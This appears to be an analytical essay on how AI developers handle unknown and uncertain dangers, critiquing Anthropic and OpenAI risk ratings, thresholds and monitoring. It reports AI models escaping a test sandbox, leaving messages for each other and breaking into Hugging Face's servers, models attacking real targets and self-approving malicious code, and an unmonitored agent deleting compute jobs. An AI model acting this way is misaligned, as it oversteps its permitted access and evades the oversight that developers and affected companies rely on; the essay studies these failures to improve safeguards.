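Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because the refrigerator coolants of the time were poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. Nobody then could have been expected to list ozone loss as a danger, because no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in the air and no one had worked out what they would do high in the atmosphere. But manufacturers knew that CFCs hardly react with anything, which was their main attraction. Even without knowing what harm CFCs might do, they could have worked out that a gas that doesn't break down would build up, and that any harm it did would last a long time.

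In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues reported finding CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, and wrote that the chemicals posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight would break up CFCs in the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Even then, the worst damage came as a surprise. Scientists' models, which left out chemical reactions on polar clouds, had predicted a slow, modest loss. In 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. They found the loss because the station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but the data-processing software flagged them as possible errors.

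Tracking where the gas went would have reduced the damage, and so would limiting the release of such a long-lived gas while alternatives were still available. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted CFCs, required countries to review the limits at least every four years in case of further surprises. In 1990 they agreed to much stricter limits.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models should have stayed in a sealed environment, but they reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The models ran their own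 code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, and on 20 July it connected that activity to the attack.

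Some of what happened was hard to foresee. The models used software flaws that nobody had reported, and they cooperated across tests that should have been separate. But OpenAI had received several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw a model leaving messages for others and saw models using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.
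- In early July, the models' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response didn't know about the messages.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs, but it hadn't used them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That finding may be too favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

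The particular flaws were unknown at the time, but the escape was missed mostly because of a failure to look and, after May, a failure to pass on what one team had already seen.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI listed unauthorized action by the model itself as one way cyber harm could occur, including during development.

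### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic introduced biological-weapons filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't cover the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, and Anthropic admits that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

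A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have alerted reviewers to dangerous conversations. The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic discovered this, but it describes the review that followed. Anthropic had a model search every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

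Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This is reassuring, but the conclusion depends on how well the model searched the transcripts, since people read only 92 of them.

Anthropic missed this gap almost entirely because it did not check for it. Biological misuse was one of the best-known dangers on the company's list and had its own threshold and filters, but the February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Checking that the filters were on did not require imagining a new kind of danger. If traffic was steady, a weekly check would have caught the gap after at most about 3 million exchanges.

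Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, because a company that missed one gap for eleven months has less reason to trust its other checks.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both listed the dangerous capability but overlooked a place where a model could use it. OpenAI gave its tests less protection than its released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's security work earlier in the year "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A developer can list every system in which its models run and check the safeguards on each, even though it can't list every possible danger.

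### Preparing for a danger nobody has described

After releasing Model M, its developer could monitor how people use it. Companies already do this for known kinds of misuse. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much more harm people did with AI than they could have done without it. To find unknown dangers, the developer also has to look at conversations that don't match any category. Mowshowitz suggests Anthropic's internal monitors should flag anything they don't understand, and that a small share of apparently harmless activity should also be checked. Model M's developer might have staff read 1,000 random conversations a week and write down any uses they hadn't expected.

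The developer could also release Model M in stages, first to a few thousand users and then more widely if nothing surprising happens. This only helps if it can reverse each step. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, other people will keep their copies. Publishing weights therefore calls for more caution, even when nobody can name the harm. Staging can also begin inside the company. Anthropic first used Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than its public ones, only in places with better controls.

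Using several safeguards helps if they fail for different reasons. One setting turned off both Anthropic's filters and its logs, which had looked like separate safeguards. For Model M, the developer could assign the filters and the monitoring to separate teams using separate systems, then switch one off to test whether the other detects the shutdown.

Most tests start from a threat scenario, so they tend to find what their designers had in mind. The developer could give some testers no scenario and ask them only to find things that would surprise the company. Some of these testers should come from outside the usual biology and security specialties. This kind of testing can add dangers to the list, but it can't show that a model is safe, because nobody knows what share of the possible surprises the testers have covered.

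Incident reports let companies learn from dangers that others have already run into. In July, OpenAI disclosed an incident that it had treated as unprecedented, which prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, because an outside company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Meta later reported that its models had also broken into real systems during testing.

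California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a gap like Anthropic's, which involved no known harm and no deception by a model, would probably not count as one. Reports of such near misses are often the most useful because other companies can act on them before anyone gets hurt.

Finally, the developer needs time to respond. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models without permission. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes, but they had already had access for several weeks. A fast response does little good if the company is slow to notice the problem. Model M's developer should also decide before release who can shut the model down at night, and keep an older model ready for customers to use if that happens.

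### How companies look for new dangers

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes "research categories" for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. These abilities include acting independently over long periods, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI said it was developing threat scenarios and better tests for them.

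This list was quite farsighted. It included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards fifteen months before models did something similar at Hugging Face. But OpenAI still didn't monitor the tests in which these dangers appeared. A research category would be more useful if it came with a few easy precautions, such as monitoring any test in which a model might show the ability.

OpenAI's criteria for formal tracking are also poorly suited to finding unfamiliar dangers. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. CFCs in 1930 would have failed at least the first two criteria, since nobody could describe how they would cause harm or measure it. A company can sensibly use the criteria to decide where to set thresholds, because it can't enforce a threshold it can't measure, but it shouldn't also use them to decide which dangers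 to look for.

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can object to the criteria as well as the list. Reports must also cover noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from the company's earlier descriptions, and employees can report possible violations anonymously. These last two provisions may do more to reveal unexpected dangers, because the company can apply its criteria only to dangers that someone has already suggested.

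In August, Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, might contribute to a catastrophe. It argued that these scenarios were enough to judge the risk from such models. Mowshowitz objects that a catastrophe could still happen in some other way. Anthropic designed its defences with the list in mind, so they should work better against those eight scenarios than against something unexpected. In his view, handling the eight would be strong evidence of safety only if they were a "held out test set", meaning scenarios that nobody had specifically prepared for.

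Incidents provide some scenarios of this kind. After each incident, at its own company or elsewhere, a developer could publish whether its list had included the danger and whether its safeguards covered the place where it occurred. If the list had missed three of the last ten dangers, the developer would have good reason to spend more on looking for unlisted ones, though it couldn't use that record to calculate the probability of another surprise.

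### How much precaution is enough?

The obvious objection is that precaution against unknown dangers has no natural limit. Someone can always imagine one more danger, and no evidence will rule it out. If such a possibility justified a week's delay, it would justify another week after the first. An appeal to mere possibility also supports releasing Model M, since the release might prevent a catastrophe no one has imagined.

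One reply is to judge these procedures by their cost and how easily the developer can reverse them, without estimating the probability of an unknown danger. Suppose reading random conversations costs Model M's developer $1 million and a gradual release costs $10 million. Both would help with many kinds of surprise, and the developer can stop either one if it proves useless. Most of the benefits of release still arrive, a few weeks late. An indefinite delay gives up those benefits entirely, and since nobody knows what danger the delay is meant to prevent, no evidence can show that it should end.

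This reply still requires judgement about how likely surprises are, because the developer has to decide how much to spend. A company that spends nothing is assuming that surprises will be rare or harmless. The overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring would have seemed excessive to many people before July, and the company accepted it only after its models had broken into another company's systems. But a developer doesn't need to know the probability of a danger it can't describe. It can set a budget using its record of past surprises, then choose the procedures that would reveal a problem soonest or undo the most damage for the money.

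## Where current frameworks treat one kind of incertitude as another

Developers rarely specify which kind of incertitude they face, so they sometimes respond to one kind with a method meant for another. A committee that can't defend a probability may issue a rating that looks like a probability, or it may order more tests when its members disagree about what a word means. Many of the clearest examples come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes its reasoning in such detail, including a 186-page risk report in August 2026.

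### "Very low" and "low"

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company rated four dangers in words. It rated them again in August:

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low but not negligible |
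| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) attributes the rise in the misalignment rating mainly to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In late July, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious action, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

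Anthropic hadn't yet read the transcripts. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The rating for known weapons changed because of the eleven-month filter gap. Anthropic became less confident about automated research as its best tests saturated. ai.rud.is mistakenly describes the automated research rating as unchanged, an easy mistake because Anthropic called that risk "low" in some passages and "very low" in others in February.

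The February ratings had no numerical scale. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it sometimes prioritizes threats by roughly estimating expected damage and sometimes by reasoning informally. It wrote that the probabilities for automated research were "difficult to assess" and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. The rating was "very low", even though this description is close to the definition of strict uncertainty.

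Anthropic has a partial answer. Its staff mostly couldn't agree on how likely a catastrophe would be once AI can do nearly everything researchers do, and it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from that point. If the chance that a model has this ability is tiny, the overall risk is tiny too, however likely a catastrophe would be if the model had it. But then the rating is only as good as the evidence about whether the model has the ability, which was mainly the staff survey that METR found inadequate.

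The August report came closer to giving numbers. According to Mowshowitz, for new biological and chemical weapons Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. The estimates for the whole sequence range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is exactly what multiplying the three steps gives if there are ten such actors.

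The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. One estimate that Anthropic cited in February puts the total harm of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. For a catastrophe of that size, the expected loss would be $800 million per decade at the low end and $320 billion at the high end. AI would account for only part of that loss, but a precaution that cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the danger would still be well worth taking at the high end, though not at the low end. Calling the risk "low" therefore isn't enough to decide whether to take the precaution. Mowshowitz thinks the whole range is too optimistic, and that 2% per decade would already make this an extremely important risk.

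A verbal rating can also stay the same when the assessed risk rises. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used almost the same words the following February. In April, Anthropic again rated the risk very low for Claude Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than for earlier models.

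Verbal risk ratings are also harder to add up than percentages, so mistakes in the total are easier to miss. In August, Anthropic divided misalignment risk into parts and rated one of them, the risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model, as "low". Because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, Mowshowitz points out, the overall risk was at least "low" before Anthropic added any caution, and its arguments couldn't have supported "very low".

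The larger problem with the August change is that "low" now has two meanings. It can mean that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe has become more likely, or that its estimate is the same but less certain. The first calls for stronger safeguards and the second mainly for investigation, at least until the results are in. On a charitable reading, Anthropic rates each danger by the top of its defensible range, so a wider range leads to a worse rating. That would be a sensible rule under strict uncertainty, but the company would have to announce it and apply it every time. For new weapons, it instead gave the risk level and the uncertainty separately, which is clearer.

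Even there, the uncertainty disappeared when Anthropic made its determination. The February evidence on new weapons was mixed:

- Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology on which people with PhDs had scored 0.14, though Anthropic considered the test a weak signal.
- Anthropic was unable to rule out that the slightly older Opus 4.5 matched or beat experts at analysing genetic data.
- In a trial with PhD-level experts, the plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 would be enough to clear the model.

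Anthropic also admitted that it had no detailed account of which kinds of help would matter most. It still concluded, without qualification, that its models "do not meet" the threshold. As a result, its filters didn't yet cover all the uses this danger might involve. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic gave a better reason for limiting the filters: broader ones could seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. A developer can openly weigh that harm to research while admitting that it doesn't know whether the model is over the threshold.

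Anthropic's general defence is that the measurements are immature, and an invented figure would mislead people more than an adjective. It is right about single figures, but a range avoids false precision, and the August report shows that the company can produce one. A developer might also worry about publishing alone, since a company that admits to "up to 2%" looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. Anthropic has handled part of this problem well. Its February ratings covered both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does, and it promises in its current policy to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

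### More evidence for a dispute about words

When committee members disagree about what a threshold means, they lack a definition. Ordering another test can feel like progress, but it treats the problem as a missing fact, as it would be under strict uncertainty.

The February survey contained an example unrelated to how Anthropic counted the answers. The 16 employees also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical participant thought the model doubled their output. The median was right at Anthropic's threshold for automated research at the time if that threshold meant doubling researchers' productivity, but it showed very little if the threshold meant doubling the pace at which models improve. Surveying 1,600 people instead of 16 would not have settled which meaning was intended.

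The August report included a newer test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Naming a score in advance is an improvement because it commits the company to something outsiders can check. But if the next model scores 86%, one employee might say it can now replace the researchers. Another might reply that researchers also decide which problems are worth working on, and CoBench doesn't test that. Adding more problems to the test would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

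This causes delay, which tends to favour whatever the company is already doing. Anthropic could fairly answer that nobody knew in advance how to define automated research, and that it needed to learn from trying. It was also right to rewrite the threshold when readers found a second meaning in it.

Some disagreements among experts do call for more evidence. In February, Anthropic found it hard to translate biology scores into real-world danger, partly because experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters in a laboratory. Anthropic was right to describe this as uncertainty, because the dispute is factual and laboratory trials could help settle it.

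### Silence taken for safety

A developer has no findings about a danger it hasn't looked for. If it reports only findings, the gap can look like good news.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The company tests only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess and thinks its models are probably strongest there. In February it concluded from this that its models didn't meet the threshold in any of the fields. The inference is reasonable as a first guess, since a model that falls short in its strongest field probably falls short in the others, but Anthropic hadn't examined those other fields. By August, it had started interviewing people about them. One person thought AI had sped up robotics research by about 10%, and people in biotechnology saw little effect so far because laboratory work was the bottleneck.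 These few interviews gave Anthropic some evidence about the other fields, though not much.

The filter gap had a similar cause. In February, Anthropic described sending identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that its filters blocked the same content on all three. This was a good check for those routes, but it didn't cover the contractors' platforms. Anthropic still rated the overall danger from known weapons "very low".

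Monitoring can create the same false comfort. One of Anthropic's monitors covers 0.2% of certain internal traffic in which models use tools, according to ai.rud.is. If a model took ten harmful actions there, random sampling at that rate would have about a 2% chance of catching at least one. Other monitors overlap with this one, so the true chance is higher, but finding nothing in that traffic is still much weaker evidence that nothing happened than finding nothing in traffic the company checks in full.

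In one case, Anthropic found a group of unmonitored agents only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Cyberattacks are a harder case. Anthropic gives them no rating of their own, but cyber incidents changed its misalignment rating, and it has kept Mythos 5 on invitation-only access because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Someone who read only the four ratings could miss that Anthropic saw a serious danger there. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights and broader filters. Anthropic acted on a danger for which its policy sets no threshold, which supports its argument for flexibility. But outsiders have no stated standard for judging the decision, or for noticing if the company decides differently next time.

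In two other places, Anthropic dealt better with what it didn't know. It paid specialists to search private online forums for ways around its biology filters, and they found none that worked universally. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to say" whether none existed or the searchers hadn't reached the places where people trade them. It also listed findings that would cast doubt on its February argument about sabotage, so readers can check later whether any have occurred. Examples include a score above 60% on a test of whether a model can do harm unnoticed, or fewer than 25 technical staff having a meaningful view of a sensitive use of a model.

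In the same argument, though, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the range of possible sabotage was "deeply understood", then claimed, with no way to know, that its eight scenarios and others like them covered "the vast majority of relevant risk".

### Plausibly could

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models applies when people rely heavily on AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, "such that it is plausible these AI systems could" carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Here "could" refers to what the systems would be able to do if something directed them towards sabotage, and "plausible" refers to how well the evidence supports that claim. A developer that borrowed this threshold and applied safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" having reached it would be adding a third hedge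 to these two.

Hedges that each sound like a small precaution can combine to set a very low bar. Suppose the developer takes "could" to mean succeeding at least one time in ten, "plausible" to mean at least a 10% chance that the systems are that capable, and "cannot rule out" to mean at least a 5% chance that a full review would find this plausible. Multiplying these minimums gives 1 in 2,000, and that is only the chance that the systems would succeed if they tried. The developer would be mistaking a weak standard of evidence for a high level of danger, since almost any widely used AI agent might meet that standard.

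The third hedge, "We can't rule out that it is plausible", is also odd in itself, because it makes sense only if the developer hasn't finished reading its own evidence. Whether sabotage is plausible depends on that evidence, so a developer that has read it should know.

Anthropic avoids the third layer because its current policy has no general trigger standard. In February it also avoided the other two, because when it determined that some of its models met the threshold, it quoted wording that left out the clause with "plausible" and "could". The remaining criteria were that the models write large amounts of critical code or are otherwise relied on, have extensive access, and can pursue goals independently to a moderate degree. These are mostly facts about how the company uses its models, so they are easier to check than the full definition. The omission did no harm because Anthropic accepted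 that the threshold applied. If it had concluded that the threshold did not apply, outsiders would have needed to know which wording it had used.

### From "merely plausible" to "harder to rule out"

The policy then seems to reverse the usual order of "plausible" and "hard to rule out". Once a model meets the threshold, the developer should argue that the model won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects that this argument can be simple while the risk is "merely plausible", but will need more support as the risk "becomes harder to rule out". Normally, saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a weaker claim than calling it plausible, because it needs no supporting evidence, but here it describes the more serious stage.

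On the most charitable reading, nothing is reversed, and "harder to rule out" refers to how much work the safety argument takes. At first the developer can answer a plausible worry in one step, by showing that its models aren't capable enough to sabotage anything important without getting caught. When the models improve, that answer no longer works, and the developer needs monitoring, restrictions on access and evidence about how the models behave.

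This reading fits the rest of the passage, which lists those extra measures. But under it, a developer must decide when the simple argument no longer holds. Anthropic's list of findings that would undermine its February argument partly fills that gap. The policy would be clearer if it dropped "merely plausible" and required the longer argument as soon as tests can no longer show that the model lacks the ability.

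### Applying safeguards and lifting them

Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and would lift them only once it could. Both decisions follow the same standard, even though Anthropic seemed to need much less evidence to apply safeguards than to lift them.

A real difference arises when deciding to apply safeguards and deciding to leave them off require different evidence. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required its stronger protections for every model whose general ability, as judged by automated tests, is similar or greater. It reserves the more expensive trials with human participants for weaker models, to find out whether less protection is enough for them.

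Applying safeguards without waiting for full trials is justified when their burden is small compared with the harm they may prevent, because hastily turning them on is then a much smaller mistake than hastily turning them off. It also corrects for the company's own incentives, since staff under pressure to release a model have more reason to look for a result that clears it than for one that restricts it. Full trials are also too slow to run on every leading model.

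The drawback is that nobody tests the models that matter most. Anthropic didn't repeat its planning trial for Opus 4.6 and instead reported the result for Opus 4 from nine months earlier. It wrote that its better-protected models "potentially do meet" the threshold and that it was highly uncertain about this. This is a very good way to describe strict uncertainty, and much better than presenting a precaution as a finding. But the company had no plan for resolving the uncertainty, so a provisional safeguard had become permanent by default. This is tolerable for filters that few people notice, but it would be much harder to defend for a long delay or a ban on a whole field of research.

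Switching costs justify a smaller difference between the thresholds for applying and removing safeguards. If every change to Model M's filters cost $5 million in engineering and disruption, the developer should switch them on only above 1.25% and off only below 0.75%. Otherwise, each new test might lead it to switch them again. Switching costs raise the threshold for applying safeguards as well as lowering the one for removing them, so they don't justify a company applying safeguards at 1% but requiring 0.01% before removing them.

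A stricter standard for lifting protections works best when the developer says what would meet it. In 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks, built a new monitor for them, and then restarted most. Some are to stay paused until a person has reviewed them, and others until an updated monitor is ready. The protections on Opus 4 never had a comparable condition for ending them.

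Developers can also make safeguards too easy to lift. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company may depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, generally in the next of its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. In February, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations after the fact for signs of biological misuse, because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on.

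That may well have been a good decision. A company needs to be free to drop a measure that wastes its staff's time, and Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against known weapons at least as strong overall. But the decision to weaken a measure didn't depend on any new evidence about what the models could do, and the public learned of it only afterwards. A developer could keep this flexibility and still announce such a change on the day it takes effect, and explain why it thinks the remaining safeguards are enough.

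## A definition of plausibly reached, and how to apply it

The AI industry hasn't settled how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum called this an open question in February 2025, and three months later the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) offered "initial guidance" for biology. A good definition of "plausibly reached" would have to meet five requirements:

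- It excludes some models, such as a spam filter from 2010.
- It responds to evidence, so a test result can change the answer in either direction.
- It doesn't reward a developer for testing less.
- Outsiders can check it. The British government's version of this requirement, which Pistillo quotes, is that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree".
- It tells the developer what to do next.

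### The proposed definition

The following definition is a proposal, which no company or law has adopted:

> A model has plausibly reached a threshold when there is a specific, evidence-backed account of how it meets the threshold on at least one admissible reading, and that account has survived adequate testing. If a developer has not adequately tested a model, the developer treats the model as if it had plausibly reached the threshold.

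An account is specific if it names who would use the model, which steps the model would help with, and a test result that would show the account is wrong. A worry doesn't count as an account until someone can name such a result.

Testing is adequate if it meets three conditions. It must cover every step the account depends on. The testers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would. The developer must also announce in advance which result would defeat the account, and that result must be strong enough to bring the highest defensible probability below the cut-off for the least burdensome safeguards that would help.

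Weak models need very little testing. If a new model does no better on standard tests than an older one that the developer has properly cleared, that comparison is enough, provided the tests still distinguish better models from worse ones. The spam filter needs no testing, because general knowledge is enough to clear it.

Anthropic's August assessment of its own research shows the difference the definition could make. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Under the proposed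 definition, Anthropic would probably have had to announce in August that it had plausibly reached the threshold, even though it thought it probably hadn't. It would still have needed evidence that automation had caused much of the speedup.

### Who has to prove what

Under the proposal, if a developer has tested its model properly, someone must first explain how the model could be dangerous, and the developer must then rebut that explanation. A developer that hasn't tested properly must prove from the start that its model is safe.

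*Affirmative safety* (2024) would put the whole burden of proof on developers, who would have to show regulators that a high-risk system's risks were below set limits before developing or deploying it. One such limit is 1 in 100,000 for some dangers from AI-enabled biological weapons. The paper compares this to nuclear power, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

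Tests alone could hardly show that an AI system meets such a limit. Showing with 95% confidence that even a simple failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. The paper would also accept evidence about a model's internal workings and training, but acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Requiring this proof today could therefore stop frontier development altogether. There may be a case for stopping it, but that case would need much more support than a case for switching on filters.

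Pistillo's proposal is closer. His draft wording, adapted from METR, would require a developer to act when a system is "plausibly capable" of a dangerous precursor skill and the developer can't show through a safety case that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting.

The draft wording doesn't define "plausibly". It also has the developer act only if the conditions on capability and safeguards both hold, so a good argument about safeguards can make the question of capability irrelevant. The definition proposed here treats the two questions separately, because if Model M's filters fail next year, people outside the company will need to know what the model can do without them.

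### The best case for each rival

"Plausibly reached" could instead mean that the developer hasn't ruled out that the model has reached the threshold. As the spam filter shows, this definition can't help a developer decide which models need safeguards. But it does cover models that are dangerous in ways nobody has managed to describe. It also guards against treating a test result as the most a model can do, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer call "a dangerous mistake" in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*.

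A fixed probability is a stronger rival definition. Collman and colleagues argue that sound risk management requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that NASA and other mature organisations publish theirs. The point of publishing a number is largely to let people challenge it. Numbers can also be scored later, while words like "plausible" are hard to score.

The proposed definition also relies on a probability, since the cut-off determines which results defeat an account. A developer with good records on comparable models could estimate the probability directly. The two approaches differ when nobody has such records, because assessors whose probabilities are far apart could still agree that an account is specific, has some evidence behind it and hasn't been defeated.

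A vote among experts is quick and easy to report, and experts can weigh confidential or informal evidence that no formula would capture. But the result depends heavily on the question. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic thought its models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Most of the researchers whose views Zinner reports doubted that the company had crossed its threshold by mid-July. These views are compatible, since they answer different questions about different dates, but a company could truthfully quote whichever majority it preferred. Requiring a majority is also too demanding for filters that are worth using even if the probability that a model has reached the threshold is only 1%.

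### What the developer does after the finding

The developer should first apply provisional safeguards, choosing the least burdensome ones that would prevent most of the harm. A long delay would need a separate argument. Lighter safeguards can also make it easier for developers to be honest about reaching a threshold. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached its higher thresholds, because the policy attached very burdensome measures to them.

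The developer should then publish a short statement of what it doesn't know and which kind of uncertainty that is. It should also state whether the finding rests on evidence of danger or on missing tests, since governments and competitors have much more reason to respond to evidence of danger.

The developer should also set a date for deciding whether the model has reached the threshold, allowing more time for biology than for cybersecurity. On that date, it should announce that the model has reached the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the question is still open. If the question is still open, the developer should explain why and set a new date. The announcement should be easy to find. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

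A developer may prefer to skip the trial and keep the safeguards permanently. Anthropic said in August that it was acting as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, according to Webull. Skipping the trial is reasonable when the safeguards are filters that inconvenience few people, as long as the company says openly that it has stopped trying to find out whether its models are that capable.

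Finally, the developer should name the result that would let it lift the safeguards. Rewriting the threshold shouldn't count as such a result. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would rather companies honour thresholds even then. A company that thinks its threshold is wrong can first determine that the model has plausibly reached it, then revise the wording for later models.

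### Model M

Model M's written scores and small trial support an account of how it could help novices, and the 20-point increase in the trial meets some admissible readings of "significantly help". The trial was too small to rule out that account, and the testers never trained the model further on biology. Because this testing was inadequate, Model M counts as having plausibly reached the threshold.

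The developer switches the filters on and releases the model on schedule. Its statement might look like this:

| What remains | Kind of incertitude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| People read "significantly help" in five ways | Ambiguity | Settle the definition, using invented results |
| The probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20% | Strict uncertainty | Bound the effect with a larger trial |
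| Chance will affect the trial's result | Risk | Estimate the sampling error |
| The model may help in ways nobody has tested | Ignorance | Monitor use and keep the release reversible |

The definition has to come before the trial because it determines what the trial measures. Suppose the committee settles on an increase of at least 20 percentage points in novices' success on the laboratory task. The developer trains a test version of the model on biology, recruits 75 novices for each group, and announces that it will remove the filters if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below 20 points.

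A model that made no difference would pass this test about 80% of the time, and a model that raised success by exactly 20 points would pass about 2.5% of the time. A pass is therefore 32 times as likely from a model that makes no difference, so passing would lower even the highest defensible probability from 20% to about 0.8%. That is below the filters' cut-off of 1%, so passing the test would justify removing them.

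If 20 of the 75 novices succeed with Model M and 19 of 75 succeed without it, the interval for the difference runs from about minus 13 to plus 15 percentage points, and the developer removes the filters. If 34 succeed with the model and 19 without it, the interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. The account has then survived an adequate test, and the developer keeps the filters on because of that result rather than because it hasn't tested the account.

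### Four hard cases

Suppose the only evidence about a new model is a score of 97% on a benchmark where older, safe models score 95%. A safe model would probably do as well, so the score is no reason to think the model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model is safe either. The developer should treat the model as having plausibly reached the threshold, say that this is because the benchmark is saturated, and find a harder test.

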